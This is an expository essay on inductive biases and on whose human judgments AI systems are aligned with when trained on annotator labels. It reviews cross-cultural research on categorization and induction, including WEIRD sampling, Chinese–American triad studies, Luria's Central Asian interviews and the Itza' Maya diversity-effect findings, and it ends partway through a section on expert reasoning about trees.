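# Whose Inductive Biases Should AI Generalization Be Aligned With?

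## What an inductive bias is and how people's judgments reach an AI system

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. Suppose someone points at a cow and calls it a "dax", a nonsense word. The word might also apply to chickens, because cows and chickens are both animals, or to grass, because cows eat it. The example fits both generalizations, so a person who feels sure of one is relying on an assumption that did not come from the example.

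People differ in the assumptions they draw on, and some of these differences seem to run between whole groups, such as people in different countries, or people who farm and people who fish. This now matters in practice for AI, because developers increasingly want systems to generalize as humans do, and they find out how humans generalize by asking particular people. If those people favour the chicken and many others would favour the grass, a system that matches them is human-like only in a rather narrow sense. The evidence is uneven on how large such differences are and how many of them are differences of inductive bias at all.

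### Why every learner needs one

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner without bias could not generalize. He used "bias" to mean any basis for choosing between generalizations "other than strict consistency with the instances", as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's survey of the subject.

A learner with no preferences treats every way of dividing objects into daxes and non-daxes as equally plausible. If it has been told that the cow is a dax, and four objects remain (a chicken, a horse, some grass and a bucket), there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to divide those four. The chicken is a dax in eight of them. Telling the learner whether the horse is a dax rules out half of the sixteen, but the chicken is still a dax in four of the remaining eight, because each division that includes the chicken is matched by one that differs only in leaving it out. However many objects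 the learner is told about, it learns nothing about the others. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) cites the later no-free-lunch theorem, which extends this point to statistics. Averaged over all possible distributions of data, and without prior knowledge, no learning method generalizes better than any other.

A preference for the simplest hypothesis is itself an inductive bias, and it is hard to state. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why with an invented colour word, "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before some future time *t* and it is green, or if nobody examines it before *t* and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after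 *t* will be green, while the second predicts that it will be blue.

Whether a word needs a time in its definition depends on the language one starts from, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, so "grue" can't be dismissed just because its definition mentions one. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before *t* if they are blue, and to all other things if they are green. Speakers who had "grue" and "bleen" as their basic words would have to mention *t* to define "green". Goodman's own explanation for why people project "green" into the future rather than "grue" was that they have done so many times before, whereas "grue" has no such record. He called this entrenchment. It describes a practice and gives no independent reason for it. Goodman was writing about logic, not about cultures, but his answer leaves room for two communities with different records of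 use to extend the same evidence differently without either making a mistake.

*The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) states this difficulty mathematically. A common proposal measures a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of its shortest description in some language, and gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Muhlstein proves that, for any finite set of hypotheses, one can choose a description language that ranks them in any order. One description language is also simpler than another only relative to whichever language a person took as the default.

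### Two people and a bale of hay

We can use Bayes' rule to put numbers on this, with only two hypotheses about the cow. Under "same kind", daxes are animals, and under "goes together", they are cows and the things found with cows. A prior expresses an inductive bias as the probabilities a person gives each hypothesis before seeing the data. Person A gives 0.7 to "same kind" and 0.3 to "goes together", and person B does the reverse. To apply Bayes' rule, each person multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, and then rescales the two results to add up to 1.

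The cow is equally likely under both hypotheses, so the multiplication leaves each person's prior unchanged. A expects the chicken to be a dax and B expects the grass to be one, though both have seen the same single example and neither has reasoned badly.

Now the speaker calls a bale of hay a dax as well. Hay is not an animal, so this is unlikely under "same kind": say 0.05, to allow for loose usage or a slip of the tongue. Under "goes together" say 0.5. For A, "goes together" scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and "same kind" scores 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so the probability of "goes together" becomes 0.15 / 0.185, or about 0.81. For B the scores are 0.35 and 0.015, and the probability is about 0.96. If a milking stool then turns out to be a dax, with the same likelihoods as the hay, the probabilities of "goes together" run as follows:

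| | Person A | Person B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any example | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| After the cow | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| After the hay | 0.811 | 0.959 | 0.148 |
| After the milking stool | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.019 |

Priors therefore matter most when data are few, but more data reduce their influence only if they fit one hypothesis better than another. A thousand more cows would have left A and B exactly where they began, since every cow fits both hypotheses. A and B came closer to agreement only because the hay fitted one hypothesis much better than the other. Muhlstein's results add further limits. A learner who gives a hypothesis a probability of zero can never come to believe it, whatever the data. Learners who rule nothing out do eventually converge, but no fixed amount of data is enough for every pair of priors.

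Large AI models train on so much text that their inductive biases may have little effect where the text distinguishes between hypotheses. The biases show in cases that the training data leave open, and researchers can construct such cases. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) describe a task in which green diamonds are "daxes" and purple circles are "feps". The learner then has to classify a green circle, which is a dax by colour and a fep by shape. Based on earlier psychological work, they expect people to choose by shape. If a single purple diamond labelled "fep" is added, shape no longer predicts the label, so a learner that looks for a rule goes by colour, as people typically do. A learner that relies on overall similarity to past examples stays undecided, because the purple diamond shares neither colour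 nor shape with the green circle.

Dasgupta and colleagues ran versions of this test on neural networks, with data ranging from points on a plane to text and images. Standard networks learned some features more easily than others and tended to generalize by similarity rather than by rules. Nobody had deliberately given them either preference. Dasgupta and colleagues recognize that whether these preferences are bad depends on the task. A rule carries over well to new combinations of features, but it can also be wrongly applied to rare cases that need separate treatment.

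### Same example, different answers

A and B may disagree about the chicken because they have different priors or because they have had different experiences. Suppose A knows cows from a page of farm animals in a picture book, while B has watched a herd graze every morning. They could have begun life with the same assumptions, updated them correctly ever since, and still disagree. *A Cultural Species and its Cognitive Phenotypes* treats culture as information in people's heads, which they acquire by learning from one another or through direct experience that norms, technologies, languages or institutions bring about. If that is right, much of what looks like a difference of priors between two societies could come from different data.

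The line between priors and experience is not sharp, because what someone concludes from experience can become their prior for the next question. B's 0.7 in the calculation about daxes, for example, is a prior that B learned from the herd. The distinction is still useful because it suggests a test. If A and B disagree because their experience differs, giving them the same relevant experience should bring their answers together. If they still disagree, different starting assumptions become the more likely explanation.

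A and B may also have read the question differently. Perhaps A takes "dax" to be the name of a kind of creature, while B takes it to be a word for things on a farm. If asked which item is the same kind of thing as a cow, both would pick the chicken. Their disagreement is then about what the speaker wants to know, and a clearer question would remove it. The triad task, a common test in which a person says which two of three items go together, carries this risk because "go together" in ordinary English can mean either that things are alike or that they are found in the same place.

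What an AI developer should do about a disagreement depends on its cause. If the question was ambiguous, the people who label the data need better instructions. If they lacked relevant experience, the developer may need more data, or data from the place where the system will operate. If they understood the question and had the relevant experience but still disagree, the developer has to decide whose generalization the system should follow, or find a way to represent more than one.

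The word "bias" can also suggest prejudice. Every learner has inductive biases and would be useless without them, whereas a prejudice is an unfair judgment about people because of the group they belong to. The two can overlap. Ilievski and colleagues class stereotyping as a human error of overgeneralization, and they describe a model making a similar error when it predicts something about an individual from the statistics of that person's demographic group. Inferring something about a member from its group can harm people, though it is harmless with emeralds. Other inductive biases, such as one that leads someone to extend "dax" to grass, involve no unfairness to anyone.

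Values, which concern what is good or worth wanting, are also distinct from inductive biases. A and B could agree on every moral question and still disagree about the chicken. Discussion of whom AI should align with tends to focus on values, and Ilievski and colleagues themselves borrow a definition of alignment as making AI systems act according to our preferences. In practice, people's judgments mix values and inductive biases. A person may prefer one chatbot's answer to another's because it seems kinder, or simply because it draws the same conclusion from the facts as they would.

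### Where people's judgments enter a system, and why anyone wants them there

A language model first trains on a large body of text by learning to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In doing so, it picks up regularities left by the writers' habits of sorting and explaining things. Many other systems learn from labels, such as an annotator's statement of what a photograph shows. At a later stage of a chatbot's training, people compare pairs of outputs and say which is better. Developers often use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs and guides the chatbot's further training. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare systems, also depend on human judgment, since someone had to write or approve the answer key.

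A system's alignment target is the human judgments or behaviour that developers train or test it to match. The annotator pool is the people whose labels, ratings or comparisons make up that target. If everyone in the pool were like A, the labels would record A's way of extending "dax" as correct, and nothing in the data would show that people like B exist.

Developers rely on such sources partly because no simple formula captures what people want from a model. Ilievski and colleagues point out that predicting the next token is a stand-in for it. Researchers only partly understand how a model generalizes after this kind of training, even with human feedback added, and the result may not match what people expect.

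Ilievski and colleagues argue for closing that gap partly because people can learn from a handful of examples, recombine what they know and cope with unfamiliar conditions. They credit this to people's strong common-sense priors about the physical world and human behaviour, and contrast it with statistical systems that struggle outside their training data. Models have improved greatly since they wrote, which has weakened the contrast.

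Their argument from teamwork has held up better, because it does not require machines to be worse than people. A dermatologist who works with a program that classifies skin cancers, for example, has to judge when to rely on it, which is difficult if it generalizes to new patients in ways that no colleague would anticipate. Ilievski and colleagues think that for such a team, it is enough for the results of the machine's generalization to align with human concepts, even if the process is quite different. They also note that in many domains, human-AI teams have performed worse than the better partner would have alone.

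Matching the result, though, requires knowing whose result it is. Ilievski and colleagues write that people acquire their common-sense priors "through evolution, experience, or both". Nearly everyone probably shares the priors that come from evolution, but people with different experiences can have different priors, so a program that one dermatologist finds predictable might surprise another. Henrich (2024) observes in *WEIRD* that when researchers report "human-like" performance in AI, the humans they compare it with nearly always come from one kind of society.

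### Who takes part in psychological research

Such societies are called WEIRD, which stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, and they supply most research participants. The term comes from Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010). *The Weirdest People in the World?* compares experimental results across populations, on matters ranging from vision and fairness to categorization and reasoning. It concludes that WEIRD participants differ from other people often enough, and by a large enough margin, that they are a poor basis for claims about humans in general. One of its examples is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. A team of anthropologists and psychologists measured the illusion's strength across a range of societies in the 1960s. According to Henrich's later summary, it was strongest in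 WEIRD societies and absent among foragers.

In their 2010 review, Henrich and colleagues expected people everywhere to have a great deal in common, but argued that research on such a narrow sample cannot show which parts of psychology are shared. They listed cultural transmission, the environment and genes as possible sources of the differences between populations, without taking a position on which were responsible. A difference between two populations in their review is therefore not yet evidence of different priors, because it could equally reflect different experience or different understandings of the question.

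It is much easier to show that the sample is narrow. Henrich and colleagues relied on a count by the psychologist Jeffrey Arnett, which covered the top journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007. In those journals, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% came from Western industrialized countries, which held 12% of the world's population. In the leading journal of social psychology, 67% of the American samples consisted only of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

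In *The Neglected 95% Revisited*, Thalmayer, Toscanelli and Arnett repeated the exercise on the same journals for 2014 to 2018. The American share had fallen to a little over 60%, mainly because more samples came from other English-speaking countries and Western Europe. The "majority world", their term for the societies of Asia, Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean where most people live, still supplied only 4 to 5%.

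All six of those journals belong to the American Psychological Association, so we would expect Americans to be prominent in them. British journals provide a partial check. *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent* (Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,293 samples published between 2021 and 2023 in five journals of the British Psychological Society. The American share was far lower, at 17.7%, and Western countries together supplied 67.6%. Asia supplied 9.9%, and Latin America, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa together supplied 8.7%. This base looks broader than that of the American journals, but 13.1% of the samples had no stated country, and the Western share rises to about 78% when they are excluded. We cannot tell from the British figures whether psychology as a whole is becoming less Western, because they come from different journals and sort countries into regions differently.

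Petrutiu and colleagues also found that 36.6% of the samples came from crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. This has made psychology less dependent on students, but the samples are still not a cross-section of the public. Earlier research cited in the paper found that crowdworkers were younger, more educated, more liberal and less religious than the populations they come from.

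Societies outside the West also differ from one another. Henrich compares dividing people into WEIRD and non-WEIRD to sorting animals into penguins and non-penguins, which would group cobras with robins and ticks. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons*, an analysis of nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts and 60 large cross-cultural projects, found that Confucian cultures dominate psychology's non-WEIRD research, while Pacific Island, Caribbean, Middle African and Central Asian societies hardly appear. Much of what psychologists know about how people outside the West might answer the question about the cow therefore comes from comparing Westerners, very often Americans, with East Asians.

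## Categorization by kind or by relation

Psychologists have been asking people about the cow, the chicken and the grass for decades, usually without the nonsense word. In some versions of this triad task, people may pair any two of the three items. In others, the researcher names one item and asks which of the other two it is more closely related to. Pairing the cow with the chicken is a taxonomic match, based on shared kind, while pairing it with the grass is a thematic match, based on a relation in the world, such as one thing eating the other.

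A triad shows which relation a person finds more striking or relevant, whereas asking what "dax" means shows how far they extend a word. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (2004), cite an experiment in which American children shifted from thematic towards taxonomic matches when they heard a noun. A person who pairs the cow with the grass might therefore still call the chicken a dax, so triads are only indirect evidence about people's inductive biases.

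### Luria's interviews in Central Asia

The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria did some of the best-known early interviews on this subject. In 1931 and 1932 he took a team to villages in Uzbekistan and the mountains of Kyrgyzstan, where schools and collective farms were replacing an older way of life. His stated aim, quoted in *On One Expedition for the Study of Cognitive Processes*, was to study thought in "a very primitive economic and social environment" and record how it changed as economic life became more complex.

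In *The Making of Mind*, Luria describes five groups of people. Two of them, illiterate women in remote villages and illiterate peasants who farmed for themselves, had little contact with the new institutions. The other three were women taking short courses for kindergarten teachers, collective-farm workers and organizers with a little schooling, and women at a teachers' school. The team talked with people at length in tea houses and around campfires, and introduced the tasks gradually, as if they were riddles. After each answer, the interviewer asked for reasons and suggested alternatives, often attributing them to another man.

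A thirty-year-old peasant called Rakmat looked at drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet, and said that all four belonged together. The interviewer told him that another man had excluded the log from the group. "Probably he's got a lot of firewood," Rakmat replied. When the interviewer pointed out that the other three were tools, Rakmat agreed, but said that people with tools still need wood.

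People with only a year or two of schooling answered very differently. Given a camel, a sheep, a horse and a wagon, they removed the wagon at once because the others were animals. Luria concluded that schooling and new forms of work had changed how people think, not just what they think about.

Rakmat's answers suggest that he had the category, since he accepted that the hammer, the saw and the hatchet were tools. The word "tool" may also have had a wider meaning in these villages. Other illiterate villagers told Luria that a log was a tool too, because people make handles out of it, and one said they used the word for everything they needed. If "tool" means anything a job requires, putting the log with the saw is a match by kind. Luria took such answers as a sign that the villagers used words to connect things in practice, not to classify them. But the answers also show that whether a match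 counts as taxonomic or thematic depends partly on whose vocabulary the researcher uses, much as "grue" looks odd only to people who start from "green".

Michael Cole (1976), in his *Foreword* to the English translation of Luria's book on the expedition, doubted that theories of how children develop could explain differences between cultures. He suspected instead that schooling had changed how people used their existing ways of thinking in the unusual situation of an experiment. On that view, a villager who had been to school had learned what kind of answer such questions call for, while Rakmat may simply have understood the question differently.

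Luria's interviews cannot separate the effect of school from the effect of work, because his more educated participants had also planned production, distributed labour or prepared to teach. Cole adds that Luria went to Central Asia partly to look for evidence of the intellectual benefits of socialism, and that he regarded the work as an extended pilot project.

### Chinese and American answers in two languages

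In 1972 the psychologist L.-H. Chiu compared how Chinese and American children group pictures. As Ji and colleagues describe it, Chiu showed the children sets of three pictures, such as a man, a woman and a child, and asked which two were alike or went together, so each child could look for either a likeness or a connection. Chinese children tended to pair the woman with the child, because the mother takes care of the child. American children tended to pair the man with the woman, because both are adults.

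These studies usually test each group in its own language, so a difference between the groups could come from the language of the test rather than from the participants themselves. Ji and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by testing bilingual people. They recruited 43 European American students and 131 Chinese students at the University of Michigan, and 119 Chinese students at Beijing University. The Americans took the test in English, and the researchers randomly assigned each Chinese student to take it in English or Chinese.

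The test had ten sets of three simple words, such as "monkey", "panda" and "banana", mixed with ten filler sets. Participants chose the two words that were most closely related and explained why. Each person's score was the number of thematic pairings minus the number of taxonomic ones, so it could run from 10 to −10. The European Americans clearly preferred taxonomic pairings, while no Chinese group did. The Chinese groups had these average scores:

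| Chinese participants | Test in Chinese | Test in English |
|---|---|---|
| From the mainland, at Beijing University | 3.24 | 1.63 |
| From the mainland, at Michigan | 4.64 | −0.73 |
| From Hong Kong, at Michigan | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| From Singapore, at Michigan | 1.38 | −0.38 |

The ten sets offered 14 possible thematic pairings and only 11 taxonomic ones, so a score of zero is not a neutral point. Comparisons between groups are still fair because every group saw the same sets. The row for mainland students at Michigan includes only 25 people, and Ji and colleagues give its English score as −0.50 elsewhere in the paper.

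The fairest comparison of cultures is between students who all took the test in English at Michigan. In that group, European Americans made more taxonomic choices than Chinese students did, so the language of the test cannot explain the whole difference. It does explain some of it, because students from mainland China and Taiwan made more thematic choices in Chinese than in English. The language of the test made no reliable difference for students from Hong Kong and Singapore.

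In a second study, Ji and colleagues tested the same people in both languages, about two weeks apart. Each test used eight new sets, each with exactly one thematic and one taxonomic pairing. The 57 students in Beijing again made more thematic choices in Chinese. The 59 students in Hong Kong preferred thematic pairings to about the same degree in both languages. No Americans took part, so the comparison between Chinese and American students comes only from the first study, whose sets were less balanced.

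Ji and colleagues think the language effects differ because people learn English at different ages. Children in Hong Kong and Singapore learn it early, alongside Chinese, and may attach both languages to a single set of associations. Students in mainland China and Taiwan mostly learn it later, in a classroom, so each language may call up its own associations. But Hong Kong and Singapore are also more Westernized, which could explain the difference just as well on these data. The results are evidence against an explanation based on the Chinese language itself, because if its grammar or its word for "related" pushed people towards thematic pairings, it should have done so in Hong Kong too.

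The Beijing students in the second study had the same upbringing on both days, but their answers changed with the language. They seem to have been able to pair things either way, with the language helping to determine which way they used, so a single fixed prior does not describe them well. Annotators in Beijing might therefore produce labels somewhat more like those of Americans if they worked in English.

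All these participants were university students. According to Science News' *Cultures of Reason*, Nisbett suspected that student samples understate the differences, because Asian students encounter Western ways of thinking more often than other people in their countries do. Wang, Gao and colleagues ran the test online with 3,535 participants as part of a check on whether Chinese platforms yield good data, and reported in *Western researchers can and should be accessing Eastern samples* that the 2004 result replicated. With so many participants, the original pattern is unlikely to have been a quirk of students at two universities, but its cause remains unclear from the larger sample alone.

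### Sorting by a rule or by resemblance

Pairing a monkey with a banana draws on knowledge about monkeys. Researchers can reduce the role of such knowledge by using drawings whose features they control. In *Cultural Preferences for Formal versus Intuitive Reasoning* (2002), Norenzayan, Nisbett and colleagues showed students at Michigan a drawing of an object, such as a flower, below two groups of four similar objects. In the flower example, all the flowers in one group had short stems, and all those in the other had long stems. Each group also had a family resemblance, meaning that its flowers looked alike overall, but no other feature was common to all four.

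Norenzayan and colleagues gave 157 students 20 problems each, in which a new object resembled two groups in different ways. One flower, for example, had the stem of one group and the general look of the other. Placing it by its stem meant following a rule, and placing it by its general look meant following family resemblance. Some students had to say which group the object belonged to, and others which group it was most similar to.

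When asked which group the object belonged to, students followed the rule 67% of the time on average. European Americans, Asian Americans and East Asians did not differ reliably, although Norenzayan and colleagues had predicted a difference. When asked about similarity, European Americans followed the rule in 69% of their answers, Asian Americans in 46% and East Asians in 41%. Only 18 students from each group answered the similarity question, so these percentages are rough. The groups seem to have differed over what makes things similar but agreed about what makes something a member of a group.

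Another of their experiments put a rule in conflict with remembered examples, much as Dasgupta and colleagues later did with neural networks. Students memorized a rule that an imaginary animal came from Venus if it had at least three of five features, and from Saturn otherwise. They practised on ten animals and then classified new ones. Some belonged to one planet by the rule but looked almost identical to a practice animal from the other. East Asians made more errors on these animals than European Americans did. The groups did equally well when the rule and the resemblance agreed, and when they learned from examples without a rule. Both groups could therefore use either method, but the examples interfered with the rule more for East Asians.

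Later work has undermined the American side of the contrast. In *Do Americans Have a Preference for Rule-Based Classification?*, Murphy, Bosch and Kim (2017) ran five experiments like the flower experiment on American undergraduates and online workers, who consistently preferred overall similarity. In a sixth experiment, Korean undergraduates mostly followed the rule when asked to classify an object and mostly went by similarity when asked to judge similarity, which matches the East Asian results from 2002. Overall, the Americans used similarity more than the Koreans did, the opposite of what we would expect if Westerners preferred rules.

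### The theory of two styles and its proposed causes

Many researchers interpret results like these using the theory that Westerners think more analytically and East Asians more holistically, set out in *Culture and Systems of Thought* (Nisbett, Peng and colleagues, 2001). In this theory, analytic thinkers attend mainly to an object and its categories, and use rules, including formal logic, to understand how it behaves. Holistic thinkers attend to the whole scene, look for causes there, and make relatively little use of categories or formal logic.

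The theory connects the triad task to quite different tests. Ji and colleagues describe one in which people judge whether a rod is vertical while the frame around it varies in position. The frame influenced East Asians' judgments more than European Americans'. In another test, Japanese participants recalled more than Americans did about the background of a scene with moving fish. A single underlying style would explain why such differences occur together, but it is a stronger claim than any one of them, because two populations could differ on every test without the same individuals being holistic on all of them.

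Nisbett and colleagues speculate that the two styles come from different social systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that Chinese families and schools teach children to pay attention to other people and their relationships, and that this habit then spreads to relationships among objects. American upbringing puts more weight on individual autonomy. As support, they cite observations of mothers playing with infants, in which American mothers tended to name a toy truck and point out its wheels, while Japanese mothers used it to practise giving and receiving.

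Such early habits plausibly matter, but the link between passing a toy truck back and forth and pairing a monkey with a banana is still an inference. The mothers observed were Japanese, while the adults who completed the triads were Chinese and American, and nobody followed the infants to see how they would later sort things. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure social orientation and categorization in the same people, and preferably show that changing one changes the other.

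Schooling is an older explanation, and Luria's interviews provide its most vivid evidence. Research on age also offers some support. Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues, in *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, cite a 1979 study by Smiley and Brown in which preschoolers and elderly adults both preferred thematic matches. Smiley and Brown attributed the taxonomic preference of people between those ages to formal education, whose influence fades as people get further from school.

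Yet the Chinese students in the 2004 study were highly educated and still made more thematic choices than European Americans. The explanation could still hold if only Western schooling has this effect, but Carstensen and colleagues doubt that this could account for differences between regions of the same country. They also point out that studies of children often use pictures while studies of adults use words, so some of the apparent effect of age and education could come from the materials.

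Talhelm and colleagues proposed a third cause, farming, in a 2014 paper in *Science* on differences within China. Growing rice in flooded fields traditionally required neighbours to share water and labour, while a household could grow wheat more independently. According to the theory, rice farming therefore encouraged interdependence, which encouraged holistic thought, and both habits outlasted the farming. One advantage of the study is that it compares people who live in the same country, under the same government and with broadly the same written language.

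However, most of China's rice grows in the warmer south and most of its wheat in the north, so a difference that correlates with crops might also correlate with climate, local history or wealth. Ji and colleagues' results also fit poorly with a simple version of the theory, because Hong Kong lies in the rice-growing south but its students made fewer thematic choices than those in Beijing. This is only weak evidence against the theory, since Beijing University attracts students from all over China and a century of British rule could have masked an effect of farming in Hong Kong. Rice is also a less obvious explanation for regional differences in countries where it was never the main crop.

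### The same triads in Italy and the United States

Italy is one such country. In 2007, Knight and Nisbett found that secondary school students in the south made more thematic choices than those in the north, and attributed this to greater interdependence in southern society. Carstensen and colleagues repeated the comparison with adults and added an American sample. They wrote 84 triads, each with an item to match, a taxonomic option and a thematic option. For a carrot, the options were peas and a rabbit. They recruited participants online and showed them half of the triads as pictures and half as text, mixed with an equal number of fillers that hid the pattern. After exclusions, the sample included 70 Americans, 44 northern Italians and 44 southern Italians.

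Southerners chose thematic matches more often than northerners did. The estimated difference was 0.52 on the statistical model's logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.97. If a northerner had a 60% chance of choosing the thematic match on a triad, a southerner would have a chance of about 72%. The gap between countries was larger. If an Italian had a 60% chance, an American would have a chance of about 36%. The results fit Knight and Nisbett's explanation but don't directly test it, because the study did not measure interdependence.

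Even so, participants in both countries chose thematic matches more often than taxonomic ones. The Americans chose taxonomic matches more often than the Italians did, whereas Ji and colleagues' European Americans chose them more often than thematic matches. The participants may explain part of this difference, since one study tested students and the other tested adults online. The studies also used different triads, and only Ji and colleagues let people pick any two of the three items.

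The format mattered too, at least in Italy, where people made more taxonomic choices when the triads appeared as text rather than pictures. This effect was borderline, with a 95% interval that just reached zero. Carstensen and colleagues found no reliable effect of format among Americans, but their data were too weak to rule one out. They suggest that text might remind people of words that occur together or facts about categories, while pictures might remind them of the scenes in which things are found. A researcher who tested one country with text and another with pictures could still mistake an effect of format for a cultural difference.

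Carstensen and colleagues also used intraclass correlations to measure how stable the answers were. These are close to 0 when judgments are inconsistent and close to 1 when they are highly consistent. Individual people were modestly consistent across triads (0.29 to 0.37, depending on the country and format), while particular triads were very consistent across people (0.92 to 0.96). Some triads therefore dependably drew more thematic choices than others, whoever was answering, although people did not all give the same answer to a given triad.

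The same person might therefore match the carrot with the rabbit and then choose the taxonomic option in the next triad. In the earlier example, person B gave "goes together" a single prior of 0.7 for every object. The reliability figures suggest that this prior would need to vary more by triad than by person. Some of the variation probably comes from how strong or familiar each relation is. Thematic relations can also be specific to a culture, so a pairing that is obvious in one place may not occur to people in another.

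Calling someone a "thematic thinker" based on a few triads is therefore misleading. The label suggests a trait that governs all of a person's choices, but people showed a moderate tendency that depended heavily on the items. Individuals' consistency was above zero, so people do seem to have some general leaning, and populations can differ on average even when their members are inconsistent. Anyone who builds an alignment target from such judgments has to choose the triads as well as the people, because a different set of triads could make the same annotators look mostly taxonomic or mostly thematic.

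## Inferring properties from one living kind to another

The question about the cow and the "dax" asked for a prediction, whereas matching a carrot with a rabbit only shows which relation came to mind. Psychologists study similar predictions by telling people that one animal has a disease and asking which other animals have it. They call this category-based induction, because people extend a property from one category, such as cows, to another, such as horses or all mammals. Everyday knowledge depends on it. As Coley, Medin and colleagues point out in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (1996), nobody could learn that dogs bark by meeting every dog.

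Researchers try to use "blank" properties, which sound biological but are unfamiliar, such as having a certain enzyme. People should then have to rely on what they think about the animals.

### Similarity, typicality and diversity

American students' answers follow three regular patterns, which Medin and Atran, in *The Native Mind*, illustrate with mammals:

| Effect | Stronger inference | Weaker inference |
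|---|---|---|
| Similarity | From cows to horses | From squirrels to horses |
| Typicality | From bears to all mammals | From mice to all mammals |
| Diversity | From cows and squirrels to all mammals | From cows and horses to all mammals |

Horses resemble cows more than they resemble squirrels, and bears are more typical mammals than mice. People treat two dissimilar animals as better evidence about a whole category than two similar ones, which is called the diversity effect.

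In 1990 the psychologist Daniel Osherson and colleagues proposed the similarity-coverage model, which predicts all three effects. It scores an inference partly by how closely the conclusion resembles the nearest example, and partly by how well the examples cover the category. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the example it most resembles.

Suppose the only mammals are cows, horses, squirrels and mice. Each has a similarity of 1 to itself. Cows and horses have a similarity of 0.8, as do squirrels and mice, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.2. The coverage of cows and horses is (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.6, while that of cows and squirrels is (1 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.9. Horses add little to the coverage of cows because both resemble the same animals. A disease found in cows and squirrels could still be confined to those two species, so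 a person who expects it in all mammals is relying on an inductive bias, which the model is meant to state exactly.

### The Itza' Maya and the Michigan students

Researchers had documented the diversity effect among American students but had not tested it in other cultures. In 1997 López, Atran, Coley, Medin and Smith compared University of Michigan students with Itza' Maya from the Petén rainforest in Guatemala. Itza' men farm and hunt, and women run households without electricity or running water. The Itza' participants were elders who spoke Itza', a dying language. Most Itza' mainly speak Spanish, so the elders were not typical even of their own people. They also differed from the students in age, schooling, literacy and livelihood.

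Each participant first sorted cards naming the local mammals into groups that "go together by nature", then merged the groups into larger ones and split them into smaller ones. Only about a dozen people in each population did the sorting, but they agreed closely enough for the researchers to combine their answers into one category tree per population. The distance between two animals in a tree measured how different that population thought they were. The researchers then used each tree to write that population's questions, so a "diverse" pair was one that the participants' own group considered diverse.

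The two trees largely agreed with each other and with a scientific classification. Both groups made some of the same mistakes, such as placing the opossum, a marsupial, near skunks and porcupines. They differed mainly in how much weight they gave to ecology. The students sorted almost entirely by body form, especially size, while many Itza' grouped monkeys, kinkajous and other climbers together as tree-dwelling animals. The Itza' also set the otter apart because it lives in water, and counted bats as birds.

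Both groups showed the similarity and typicality effects, although the same principle could lead them to different predictions. The students thought a fox was more likely to share a disease with dogs, while the Itza' thought it was more likely to share one with cats. The Itza' recognized that a fox has a doglike snout and paws, but gave more weight to its size and how it hunts.

The large difference was in diversity. In one question, the students had to decide which disease all the other mammals on an island in Ontario have, given that wolves and deer there have one disease and wolves and coyotes have another. The students chose the disease of the more diverse pair, here wolves and deer, 96% of the time. The Itza', answering equivalent questions about their own animals, did so only 35% of the time, according to Coley and colleagues. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, a later account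 by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, gives 38%. Each person answered just four of these questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is about 60 percentage points. The 1996 account reports that the Itza' were reliably below the 50% that guessing would produce, and they tended to prefer the more similar pair.

### Rats, tapirs and a biting bat

An unwillingness to reason about imaginary diseases can't explain this, because the Itza' answered the similarity and typicality questions much as the students did. They also understood the value of a varied sample. When the researchers asked how they would check bags of corn before buying them, the Itza' preferred to see one cob from each of two bags over two from the same bag. Coley and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from different bags may not involve the same reasoning as sampling from different species.

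The reasons people gave are more informative. One Itza' woman chose a disease of rats and mice over a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She explained that rats and mice are close companions and could pass a disease to each other, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably both need to be bitten by a bat to catch the same one. Ecological reasoning sometimes led people to choose the diverse pair instead. Another person said that rats and pocket mice live only where there is corn, and stay away from the parts of the forest where other animals might catch their disease.

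The students may never have considered that a bat could carry the disease between tapirs and squirrels. If someone's only explanation for a disease in both animals is that mammals in general can catch it, the diverse pair is strong evidence that all mammals will. The evidence is weaker for someone who can think of a particular route between the two animals. Both people could be updating correctly from what they know.

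Coley and colleagues suggest two other possibilities. Some pairs that were close in the Itza' tree came from very different habitats, so people who chose them may have been looking for diversity of habitat rather than of kind. Or the Itza' may know so much about individual species that they find the category "mammal" less useful. The sorting results give the second possibility some support, since the students were more likely than the Itza' to form a few large groups.

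### American experts

If knowledge of living things explains the Itza' answers, Americans with similar knowledge should give similar answers. *Expertise and category-based induction* (Proffitt, Coley and Medin, 2000) tested taxonomists, landscapers and park maintenance workers on diseases of trees. All had worked with trees for at least ten years. In one question that Coley and colleagues describe, one disease affects white pine and weeping willow, and another affects two kinds of birch. The experts had to say which disease would affect more other kinds of trees.

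| Group | Questions about | Chose the more diverse pair |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan students | Mammals | 96% |
| Taxonomists | Trees | 86% |
| Landscapers | Trees | 71% |
| Itza' Maya | Mammals | 35% |
| Maintenance workers | Trees | 27% |

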